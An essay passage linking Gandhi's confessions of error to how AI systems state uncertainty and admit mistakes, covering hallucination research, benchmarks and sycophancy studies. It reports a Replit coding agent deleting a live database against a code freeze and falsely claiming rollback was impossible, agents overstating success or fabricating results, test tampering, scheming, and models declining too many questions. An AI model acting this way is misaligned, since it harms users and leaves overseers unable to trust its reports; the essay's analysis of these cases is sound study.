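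Nair's strongest evidence is what Gandhi said at his trial in March 1922. Gandhi told the court that he could not dissociate himself from the crimes of Chauri Chaura, that he had known he was playing with fire, and that if the judge set him free "I would still do the same". Nair concluded that a man who knows the consequences of his acts and promises to repeat them is not a safe leader. The remark does sound like the opposite of a correction. But Gandhi had halted civil disobedience the month before, so in practice he had already chosen not to do the same, and what he was promising was to go on opposing the government.

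Gandhi talked mostly about purification. After Rajkot he compared himself to Christian in *The Pilgrim's Progress*, who throws off his load of sin, and said that he again felt invulnerable and at one with his Maker. He wrote that the confession had strengthened his faith in ahimsa. He treated "sin, ignorance, weakness" as synonyms, which may explain his confidence. Someone who thinks ignorance is a kind of sin will expect to see more clearly once he has repented, and may not feel much need to check whether he does. But a person can sincerely repent of the wrong thing, and Gandhi's feeling of purity did not get the people of Rajkot the committee seats they had hoped for.

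Rajkot best fits the idea of confession as purification, because on any ordinary political view there was nothing to correct. The 1947 admission fits that idea least, since Gandhi spoke then of groping and despair, and there is no record that the admission brought him relief.

Suspicion of the third kind goes back at least to 1921. That August, Muslim tenants in Malabar, on the south-west coast, rebelled against the British and attacked their Hindu neighbours, killing many and forcibly converting others. The rebels had heard speakers from Gandhi's alliance say that British rule was about to end. Annie Besant, an English-born former president of the Congress, visited the refugees. In an article that Nair reprints, she complained that Gandhi had accepted responsibility for the "trifling bloodshed of Bombay" but not for the slaughter in Malabar, which was far worse. "It is not what they accept;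 it is what facts demonstrate," she wrote. Besant was a political rival and her article is furious, but she had noticed that a leader who chooses which of his errors to confess can look humble while leaving out the worst.

Ambedkar went further in a 1943 lecture, *Ranade, Gandhi and Jinnah*, accusing both Gandhi and the Muslim leader Muhammad Ali Jinnah of claiming infallibility and being impatient of criticism. Taken literally, the charge is false, since Gandhi had denied in 1925 that he was infallible and had confessed to a fault at Rajkot in 1939. It is fairer as a complaint that Gandhi himself decided what counted as an error. Many of his colleagues saw no error at Rajkot, and he overruled them. When Ambedkar told him that he had coerced the untouchables, and when Tagore told him that he was spreading superstition, he disagreed and admitted no error. The French writer Romain Rolland claimed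 in an admiring biography, now at Project Gutenberg, that Gandhi never tried to hide a mistake, which may be true of the mistakes Gandhi recognized.

In his talks after Rajkot, Gandhi confessed error while still demanding obedience. He told his co-workers that they could throw their general overboard, but that if they kept him it had to be on his terms. He quoted Tennyson's lines about soldiers who do not reason why, and said that they suited a satyagrahi army even better than an ordinary one. His co-workers were free to argue until they were convinced, but if that failed they had to rely on faith. He also said that a general who purifies himself enormously strengthens his army. His offer to step down carried little risk. Subhas Chandra Bose, who had won the Congress presidency that January against Gandhi's wishes, had resigned less than three weeks earlier, and nobody else in the party could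 seriously challenge Gandhi. No evidence connects Bose's resignation to the confession, but a weaker leader might have found it harder to confess.

The confession of 1947 brought Gandhi no authority, though, which counts against authority as the main explanation. Narayan writes in *Gandhi After Independence* that Gandhi's political followers had begun to turn away from him while he was still alive, and that he knew it and called himself a spent bullet. Just as the country's new leaders were celebrating their success, he told the country that the struggle it considered nonviolent had not been. No one had asked him to say so, and his former colleagues had good reason to wish he wouldn't.

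Orwell also wondered how far Gandhi was moved by vanity, by the thought of himself as a humble old man on a praying mat who shook empires. He disliked much of what Gandhi stood for, but concluded that, compared with the other leading politicians of the time, Gandhi had left a clean smell behind him. The evidence of 1947 supports Orwell's view that Gandhi's motives were sincere. But a sincere man can still overlook the errors that other people see in him, which was the fault that Besant and Ambedkar complained of. Gandhi usually confessed to having been too weak, too hasty or too trusting of his followers, and seldom to having wronged the people who accused him of it. The main exception is Virawala, an unpopular courtier whose complaint Gandhi accepted and to whom he apologised by name.

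## How an AI system should state what it does not know

Gandhi died before chatbots existed, so any rule for AI drawn from his writings is an inference. But the problem he described in the introduction to his Autobiography also arises for a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train such a model to predict text and then to answer questions. People want answers from it even though some will be false and nobody can tell in advance exactly which.

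### Relative truth in an answer

Gandhi resolved to hold to the relative truth as he saw it until he found something better. For a language model, this suggests giving the best answer available, saying how certain it is, and leaving it open to correction. If a student asks when Gandhi first spoke of his "Himalayan miscalculation", a good answer would say that it was probably in late June or early July 1919, that Gandhi himself remembered an earlier date, and that the speech in his collected works would settle the matter.

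Gandhi sometimes said what would make him reconsider. In 1919 he told the police commissioner what would make him suspend his campaign, and in 1933 he told Tagore what would make him reopen the Poona Pact. But he had no habit of saying how firmly he held a view. He acted on conclusions that seemed final for the time being and did not act on the rest, so he did not need to distinguish 70% confidence from 95%.

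A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the claims it makes with 70% confidence are true. Checking this requires many claims. Researchers can ask a model thousands of questions in an afternoon, but Gandhi led only a few national campaigns, too few to check his confidence in the same way.

A satyagrahi was supposed to suffer for his own mistakes, but if a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine, the patient suffers. The reasoning of *Hind Swaraj* therefore gives developers a strong reason to make a model's uncertainty visible, so that the person who bears the risk can decide whether to take it.

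A few writers have connected Indian philosophy with AI. A personal blog post, *A Jain perspective on age of AI* (2026), warns that people often mistake AI for an all-knowing being, when in Jain terms it is only matter arranged as data. The blogger used AI to refine the post and calls this "a kind of digital Anekantavada", which seems overstated, since a second writer doesn't necessarily bring a second standpoint. *ArGen* (2025) turns ahimsa and dharma, or righteous duty, into rules that a computer can apply, and concedes that doing so is reductive. *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2023) proposes Hindu philosophy as a starting point for less absolutist ways of giving AI systems values. The last two are mainly about which values an AI system should follow, while the best evidence on how firmly it should state a fact comes from computer science.

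### Why models guess

Computer scientists call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Part of the explanation lies in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's from other people's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Two of them, Kalai and Vempala, had already argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a model which predicts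 text well should hallucinate even under ideal conditions.

The 2025 proof compares writing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Anyone can use a language model as a sorter by accepting the statements to which it assigns a high enough probability. If no sorter can do well on some kind of fact, the model can't reliably write true statements about it. Under certain conditions, the model's error rate will be at least about twice the sorter's. Birthdays are especially hard because only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person.

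A finished model still doesn't have to guess, however. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never state a falsehood, and developers could use the later stage of training to teach a model when to say it. Kalai and colleagues think developers have had little incentive to do so, because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". They examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contained a falsehood.

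Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets ten of them right and scores 70. A company that wants to lead the rankings will prefer the second, even though it gives users 30 false answers.

Human raters add to the problem. Developers often train models on raters' judgements of which answer is better, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites evidence that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Together, the tests and the raters reward behaviour like that of the talker Bilgrami describes, who doesn't care whether he is right.

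### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should charge for mistakes and state the charge in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, the expected value of answering is

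*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is greater than zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, a mistake loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3.) At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model does better by abstaining, which scores 0.

| Confidence in the answer | Value of answering with no penalty | Value of answering when a mistake costs 3 |
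|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right is worth making. Under the new rule, the model that answered "I don't know" to 40 questions still scores 60, while the model that guessed gains 10 points, loses 90 and ends with −20.

The same arithmetic applied earlier to the use of force, where a person needed confidence above *H*/(*B* + *H*). Here the benefit *B* of a right answer is 1 and the harm *H* of a wrong one is 3, which gives 0.75 again. Gandhi's refusal to act on anything that did not seem final would put the threshold *t* close to 1. At 0.99, a wrong answer loses 99 points. That threshold might suit a question about the dose of a dangerous drug, but a model that applied it to every question would rarely recommend a film.

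Human exams have long penalized wrong answers, and Kalai and colleagues mention several Indian entrance exams that do. Their main addition is to state the confidence threshold in the test. The best policy is then always to answer when confidence exceeds the stated figure. Without a stated threshold, a model that answers readily will do better when the threshold is low and a cautious one will do better when it is high, so neither is better overall. Researchers can check whether a model follows the best policy by comparing its accuracy and errors at different thresholds.

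Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme is crude, since it treats all mistakes as equally bad and sorts every reply into right, wrong or "I don't know". A person who half remembers Kalai's birthday would say "sometime in the autumn", which is more useful than a wrong date or silence. Giving models a search engine does not remove the problem, because a test with no penalty for wrong answers still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing.

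### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AA-Omniscience* as a test of factual recall that scores wrong answers lower than abstentions. Models must answer from memory, without search. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives each model a net score from −100 to 100, where zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. This is in effect the scheme of Kalai and colleagues with *t* set to 0.5, where a mistake loses one point.

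The company also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't answer correctly. Lucky guesses count as correct, so the rate includes only the guesses that failed.

Leading models differed widely on this rate in late 2026. Artificial Analysis listed two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, was the most accurate model, with 79% of its answers correct and a net score of 67. The difference between those two figures implies that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, or roughly 57% of those it didn't get right. Some of the most capable models rarely guess, so guessing doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of ability, and the others probably guess because of how their developers trained them.

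But a model can have a low rate without answering many questions correctly. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of 0%. In an Artificial Analysis snapshot from before the current version, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

Which model is better depends on what a mistake costs. Compare Claude Fable 5.2 with an imaginary model that answers only half the questions correctly but has a rate of 4%, and so gives two wrong answers in every hundred:

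| Cost of a mistake | Claude Fable 5.2 | The cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point (*t* = 0.5) | 67 | 48 |
| 3 points (*t* = 0.75) | 43 | 44 |
| 9 points (*t* = 0.9) | −29 | 32 |

Someone settling a bar bet should prefer Fable, while someone who can't check the answers and will act on them may prefer the cautious model. This assumes that telling the models the penalty for a wrong answer wouldn't change their behaviour, although Kalai and colleagues want models to adjust to it.

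When the test appeared, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best score has since risen to 67, and the real improvement is probably larger because Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy. But much of the improvement comes from models knowing more, and a model can become more accurate while still rarely admitting what it doesn't know.

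### When caution makes an answer useless

Declining to answer can prevent many false statements. *KGHaluBench* (2026) compares two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which each described 38.8% of the test's subjects correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30% of the questions and Gemma on almost 59%. Llama's rate was lower almost entirely because it declined about 31% of the questions, while Gemma declined fewer than 3%.

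But a model can also decline too often. On the same test, GPT-oss-20B declined about 56% of the questions, and GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half. *KGHaluBench* recommends "constructive abstention", in which a model that can't answer explains where the user could find reliable information.

Some of this caution is also indiscriminate. *PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on invented concepts. The models hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant, but only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. They could often recognise an invention, but they tended to go along with questions that assumed the concept was real. The models that most often declined to explain invented concepts also tended to decline more often on real ones, so part of their good record came from a general reluctance to answer.

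A warning that an answer may be wrong helps only if it is more likely to appear on wrong answers than on right ones. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong. If it adds "I could be mistaken" to every answer, the user learns nothing about which ones to check. If it adds the warning to only 30 answers, and 18 of those are wrong, the user can trust the other 70, of which 68 are right.

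Chatbot companies often display a standing notice that their product can make mistakes. This is like the author's apology in the paradox of the preface and Gandhi's 1925 disclaimer of infallibility. A general notice may be enough for a book, whose reader can weigh the whole work, but a person who asks a chatbot one question about a drug needs to know how far to trust that one answer.

### Probability and standpoint

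"There is a 70% chance that this is true" and "this is true in one respect" can both sound modest, but they qualify a claim in different ways. The first expresses uncertainty about a claim that is either true or false, and better evidence should move the figure towards 100% or 0%. The second limits the claim to one standpoint. For example, a tomato is a fruit in botany and a vegetable in cooking, and we can be sure of both without more evidence.

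The Jain word *syat*, which marks a conditional assertion, is open to the same confusion. *Context and Complementarity* (2025) notes that translators have rendered it both as "perhaps" and as "in some way". *Fuzzy Modeling and Natural Language Processing for Panini's Sanskrit Grammar* (2010) takes the first meaning. It lists the seven Jain forms as "May be, it is", "May be, it is not" and so on, and treats them as uncertainties for a computer to eliminate. It gives "it is" a value between 0 and 1 and "it is not" the remainder, so if the first scores 0.7, the second can score only 0.3. A Jain logician would reject this, because the two statements describe a thing in different respects and can both be fully true.

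An AI system should answer the student's question about the "Himalayan miscalculation" with a probability. Gandhi first used the phrase on one particular day, and any other date is wrong. It would make no sense to say that he first used it in April from one standpoint and in July from another.

Whether doctors should be allowed to help dying patients end their lives is a different kind of question. The model should explain what the answer depends on, so "Yes, with 70% confidence" would be a poor reply. People who care most about a patient's control over her own death tend to say yes, while people who think a doctor must never kill say no, however careful the law is. Others worry mainly that old or disabled patients will feel pressure to die, and their answer depends partly on what has happened in countries that allow assisted dying. That part is factual, so the model should report the evidence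 and say how strong it is.

The division between facts and morals is therefore only a rough guide. Gandhi, who believed in one Truth, would also have insisted that a person can be uncertain about a moral question, besides seeing it from only one side. A model can show which premises lead to which answer without settling whether he was right.

AbstentionBench, a test from Meta, already has separate categories for questions that have unknown answers, rest on false premises, are subjective or leave out something important. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) reports that its method "abstains effectively" in all these categories. But "I don't know" is a strange reply to a subjective question, since the model may have plenty of relevant information. It would usually do better to set out the main views and the reasons for them.

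A confident answer can also hide the standpoint it takes. *Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (2026) asked people how AI systems treat Hindu traditions. Participants said the systems' answers often resembled devotional and mythological accounts of the gods more than abstract philosophies such as Advaita. One participant worried that users would conclude that Hinduism is simply polytheistic. The paper also reports that a single Sanskrit root can yield words with several meanings, and that the AI often picked one meaning and presented it as definitive. In such cases, the model should say that it is giving a devotional account, or one of several possible translations. Adding "I am 90% sure" would not give users that information.

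### People who disagree, and false balance

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build AI models that serve people with differing values. A model might set out the range of reasonable views on a question, argue from whichever view the user chooses, or give each answer as often as people in a given population would. On assisted dying, the first approach would help someone undecided, the second would help a debater prepare, and the third might help a pollster. Gandhi's advice to judge a Muslim from the Muslim's standpoint and a Christian from the Christian's is closest to the second approach.

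All three can go wrong when the evidence favours one side. If a third of a population believes something false about vaccines, a model that repeats the falsehood to a third of its users represents public opinion accurately but misinforms those users. Journalists use the term "false balance" for a milder version of this, in which a reporter gives two sides equal space although the evidence for one is much stronger.

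Gandhi's quarrel with Tagore over the Bihar earthquake is a good test. If a user asks what caused the earthquake, a model should say that it had physical causes and that untouchability was not among them, rather than just present both men's views. If the user asks what the disaster meant to Gandhi, the model should explain fairly and in his own terms his belief that it was divine punishment for untouchability, which it can do accurately whether or not the belief was true.

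Many-sidedness doesn't require false balance. Zenk writes in *Anekāntavāda* that people often mistake Jain logic for a kind of relativism when they separate it from the Jain account of reality. The Pluralism Project notes that Jains resist dogmatism while holding strong convictions about ahimsa and vegetarianism. A developer could have a model follow the Jain rule of stating the respect in which a claim is true. If the model can't state a respect in which an opposing view is true, it should report that people hold the view and explain why the evidence is against it.

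Somebody still has to decide which questions the evidence has settled. A developer who decides this for millions of users is in much the same position as the man who knew the elephant, and could be wrong. If the AI system gives the evidence along with the verdict, users can at least notice when the developer has wrongly classed a question as settled or unsettled.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

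OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a rulebook for the company's models, lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from errors such as a wrong medication dose. But according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary of the February 2025 edition, "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline, the weakest level of instruction, which a model could set aside because of the context alone. "Do not lie" and "Assume an objective point of view" were one level higher, so only an explicit instruction from a user or developer could override them.

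OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model may take a side when a user asks it to, but should otherwise approach questions objectively. The model should also not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

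*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning in OpenAI's new Model Spec that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model may point out overlooked consequences and help the user to reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of the user's eventual choice as a choice already made. On a moral question such as assisted dying, this would mean setting out the standpoints and leaving the user to weigh them. Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar in practice to the old one, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

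Anthropic's equivalent document for Claude is its constitution, which according to Mowshowitz emphasizes character more and rules less. When Anthropic announced a new version, it wrote that it wanted Claude to have "high standards of honesty" and to show good judgement "in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement". It makes sense to name both uncertainty and disagreement, because a model can be uncertain about a moral question on which nearly everyone agrees, and people can disagree because they weigh the same facts differently.

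These documents describe what the companies want, and their models don't always comply. OpenAI measured how often its models comply with the Spec as a whole, and found rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. When it published the new Spec, the company admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. Anthropic asks Claude for high standards of honesty, but when Claude Fable 5.2 didn't answer a question on the AA-Omniscience test correctly, it gave a wrong answer more than half the time. The test may be harsher than ordinary use, where a chatbot can often search the web, but a model that was truthful about what it didn't know would have declined many more of those questions.

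## How an AI system and its makers should admit mistakes

Even a well-calibrated model gives some wrong answers, and an agent (a model that can run commands and use other software) can also do damage. Users then need a reliable account of the mistake. The six parts of a full confession, from naming the error to saying what will change, are a guide to what that account should contain, though some of them apply only to the company behind the model.

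### The Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Nolan (2025) reports in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the software. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent wrote that it had "made a catastrophic error in judgment", had "panicked" and had run commands without permission, according to Tom's Hardware. It also admitted disregarding an instruction to show every proposed change before making it (SFist, 2025).

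The agent named its error and blamed nobody else. But it also told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, was impossible, and that it had destroyed every version. Lemkin wrote, in posts that LatestLY reprints, that the rollback worked. The agent's false claim mattered more than its remorse, because someone who believed it might have given up on data he could have recovered.

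The word "panicked" is doubtful too. People who make this kind of blunder often say they panicked, and the model learned to write from human writing. Nobody has shown that anything like panic caused the deletion.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund and announced that the company would separate the databases developers experiment on from live ones. The company therefore bore the cost and made the change most likely to prevent a repeat. Other cases would probably divide in a similar way:

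| Part of a confession | What the model can do | What its makers have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Name the error | Say which command it ran or which claim was false, and what it has not checked | Keep logs, so that people can check the model's account |
| Own a share | Say what it did, without inventing a motive | Say what access they gave it and which warnings they missed |
| Stop | Run no more commands | Shut the agent down if it continues |
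| Repair | Correct the answer, or restore a backup if the user agrees | Compensate people, and warn others whom the error affected |
| Accept a penalty | Very little, since it has no money or freedom to lose | Pay refunds and fines, and lose customers |
| Change | Avoid the error for the rest of the conversation | Change the model's permissions, training or tests |

The Replit agent would have made a better confession by stating, without drama, which command deleted which database, that the deletion broke the freeze, that the agent had stopped, and that it had not yet tested whether a rollback would work.

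### Why an honest report is useful without remorse

A defender of the comparison with Gandhi can say that much of the benefit of a confession doesn't depend on remorse. Crash investigators learn a great deal from flight recorders, which have no feelings. The owner of a deleted database likewise needs to know what happened, whether it is still happening and what he can recover.

People increasingly depend on an agent's report of its own work, because they hand it a long task and read its summary instead of watching each step. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examines false or unsupported claims in these reports and finds that 69.3% overstate success. One agent reported that it had fixed the set-up of a database, but its code threw away all the instructions for creating the tables.

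That percentage describes the false reports and doesn't show how common they are. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and software on small programming jobs that each offered a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs, most never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done, while two products, Codex and Gemini CLI, did so twice. Agents that do scientific research seem less reliable. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a benchmark in which about 80% of the inspected cases had fabricated or invalid experimental results. In October 2026 OpenAI described an agent that falsely denied what it had done.

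A person who expects punishment for telling the truth has a reason to lie. The rioters who confessed to Gandhi in 1919 had less reason to lie, because he refused to give the police their names. OpenAI has tried something similar with a language model.

### Scoring the confession apart from the answer

Developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do what scored well. Suppose a model has to write working code but tampers with the test instead, and receives 1 point because the test passes. If it admits the tampering to the same grader, it will lose the point, so it scores higher by keeping quiet.

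Joglekar and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, score a model's answer separately from its honesty about that answer. After the model answers, they ask it to report whether it followed the letter and spirit of its instructions. They score this report, which they call a confession, only for honesty, and its score doesn't affect the score for the answer. The model that tampered with the test keeps its point whether or not it admits what it did, but it can earn another only by admitting it.

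This works only if telling the truth is the easiest way to score well on the confession. A grader that can't tell a true confession from a plausible false one will reward both. Joglekar and colleagues think admitting bad behaviour will usually be easier than covering it up, especially when the behaviour is flagrant.

They trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations unlike those in its training. The tests covered false statements of fact, broken instructions, reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the real task) and scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). When the model had misbehaved or left something out of its answer, it often admitted this in the confession. Training made the confessions modestly more honest. On average across the tests, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

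If the 4.4% is a share of all cases, it overstates how well the method works. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, for example, it left about 22% of its misbehaviour unconfessed. Many of the missed confessions seem to have occurred because the model failed to identify what it had done as wrong. A model that takes a false birthday for a true one cannot confess the mistake, and separate scoring doesn't help with that. Gandhi likewise confessed the errors he recognised, but not those that Ambedkar saw.

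The method also reveals bad behaviour without preventing it, because the model that tampered with the test keeps its point. Developers have to discourage the tampering in some other way. Gandhi thought that a confession called for a penance, but if developers used a model's confessions to take points away during training, the model would probably learn to stop confessing.

Other researchers have since changed the design. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a small add-on that is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training the reporter can't alter the answers. In OpenAI's version, the same network does both jobs, so training it to confess could in theory make its main answers worse. Li (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, found that training models to admit simple factual mistakes also made them more likely to admit hidden aims.

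### Apologies that cost nothing

*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) makes a strong case that comparing a chatbot with a person who confesses is misleading. In one of its examples, a user began a conversation by telling Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer "the other day" had cost him $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to make things right, before it had any information about what the error was, and then asked what the topic had been.

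Magnus and colleagues compare chatbots' apologies with a list of twelve features that the philosopher Nick Smith finds in the weightiest apologies. Among other things, the person apologising acknowledges the facts, accepts responsibility, regrets the harm and commits to reform. Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot can offer only a rote apology, like the recorded one a caller hears while on hold to a bank. They think chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, and so cannot take responsibility or resolve to do better.

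Philosophers disagree about whether chatbots have anything like beliefs, but one of their other arguments, about memory, doesn't depend on the answer. Many chatbots keep nothing from one conversation to the next, so a model that promises never to repeat a mistake may have no record of the promise an hour later. The company may even have replaced the model by then, and the new one will be apologising for an answer it never gave. A log can make up for some of this. An agent that reads a complete record of its commands may describe them more accurately than a person could from memory, but it is reporting from a document, much as anyone else could.

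They also argue that chatbots tend to apologise whenever a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. Users can't learn from such apologies who was right, just as they can't tell which answers to check when every answer carries a warning. Magnus and colleagues accept that better chatbots could make their apologies informative. If a model apologised more for graver mistakes and didn't apologise when it had made none, users could learn from the difference.

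Developers may be making this harder. *Who's Sorry Now* (Magnus and colleagues, 2025) separates rote apologies from explanatory ones, which say how the mistake happened, and empathic ones, which focus on the harm and express regret. It cites research that users prefer apologies with explanation and empathy. A company that trains its model on users' ratings will therefore tend to get fluent explanations and expressions of sorrow, whether or not they are accurate. One chatbot in the paper told a user that copyright prevented it from linking to its sources. When he objected, it replied that it had no insight into the reasons and should not have mentioned copyright.

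An AI system's skill with the language of apology is also weak evidence of how it will behave. *AI Apology* (2024), a review of the research, describes a model that understood apologies almost as accurately as a human annotator (92.7% against 95.4%), but warns that understanding apologies is not the same as being able to apologise.

Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested whether four models behaved in line with their apologies. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player loses 2 points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, that player loses nothing and the other loses 10, so each is tempted to defect, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The researchers told two copies of the same model how the last round had ended.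 Each copy decided whether to apologise, saw the other's decision, and then chose its next move.

Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even after both players had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 apologised after the other player had taken advantage of it, and then defected even when the other player cooperated. In another experiment, a player could back up its apology by taking on some of the other's penalty points. After only one player had defected, apologies with this compensation led both players to cooperate when they were copies of GPT-5.5 or of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they were copies of Claude or of Mistral.

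Even these apologies had no consequences for the models outside the game. The past round was just a description the researchers had supplied, and the experiment ended after the next choice. At Rajkot, by contrast, Gandhi gave up an award he had nearly died to win, so people could judge his apology partly by what he had lost. Nobody yet knows whether a model can lose anything in that sense, so its later behaviour is much better evidence than its apology.

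### When the user is wrong

Suppose a model correctly says Gandhi fasted at Rajkot in 1939, and the user insists it was 1938. If the model apologises and agrees, it falsely states that its first answer was wrong and the user's is right. It probably also implies that it found a reason to change its answer. This is sycophancy, the tendency to please the user even when that means being inaccurate. It is easy to mistake for humility because the model seems to be admitting an error.

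Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured how much models change their answers when contradicted. They asked a model which of two figures was the latitude of a given city and recorded its confidence in its choice. They then told the model that another AI, with a stated accuracy, had picked the other figure. The researchers had invented this adviser, so they could vary its advice and accuracy.

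Probability theory says how much the advice should count. If the model has confidence *p* in its answer and an adviser with accuracy *a* disagrees, its new confidence should be

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*]

A model that is 80% confident should fall to about 63% when an adviser with 70% accuracy contradicts it, and should keep its answer. It should switch only if *p* is lower than *a*, when the adviser is more likely to be right than it is. Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small Google model, switched much more readily when the researchers hid its first answer from it:

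| Accuracy of the adviser who disagrees | The model should switch if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | No level, since the advice is worthless | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser no more accurate than a coin toss usually changed the model's answer unless the model was more than about 77% confident. On average, contrary advice moved the model's confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it by nearly the right amount.

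The same model was also less likely to change its first answer when it could see it, doing so in 13% of cases, compared with 33% when the answer was hidden. Seeing the answer raised the model's confidence although it added no new information. Kumaran and colleagues found both tendencies in other models, including GPT-4o, so a developer who trains a model only to resist criticism may make it less likely to correct its mistakes.

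Their results suggest a remedy that they did not test. Gemma was almost perfectly calibrated when it could see neither its earlier answer nor any advice. A developer could therefore have the model work through a disputed question again without seeing its own answer or the user's objection, and only then compare the answers and consider the user's reasons.

These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones differ widely. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* tested what happens when a user insists on something that the project's own documentation contradicts. In six replies, Claude Code and three models (Opus 5, Fable 5 and Kimi K3) never went along silently, while Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash did every time. But when Gemini 3.5 Flash ran inside Google's own coding tool, it went along in only three of six replies, so the software around a model can matter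 as well as its training.

Gandhi held to a conclusion as long as it satisfied his reason and his heart, and he did not confess error merely because people were annoyed with him. At Rajkot, his conscience moved him to confess although most of his colleagues saw no error. A developer can copy his reliance on reason by having a model change its answer when the user supplies evidence or an argument, or when checking turns up a mistake. The user's disagreement is some evidence, especially if the user is likely to know the answer, but repeating it more forcefully does not make it stronger evidence.

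It is much less clear what conscience would be in a language model, and Gandhi's inner certainty misled him about the Bihar earthquake. His reply to Tagore about the Poona Pact is a better example to follow, because he said what would change his mind. A model that still dates the fast to 1939 can likewise politely maintain that date and name a source that would settle it.

### What the makers owe

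Gandhi confessed to sharing responsibility for riots he had not joined. An AI company has much more control over what its agents do, since it trains them, decides what they can access and can switch them off. It also has to admit mistakes publicly, because a chatbot's apology usually reaches only one user. If the same model has given the same wrong dosage to ten thousand others, they will hear nothing unless the company tells them.

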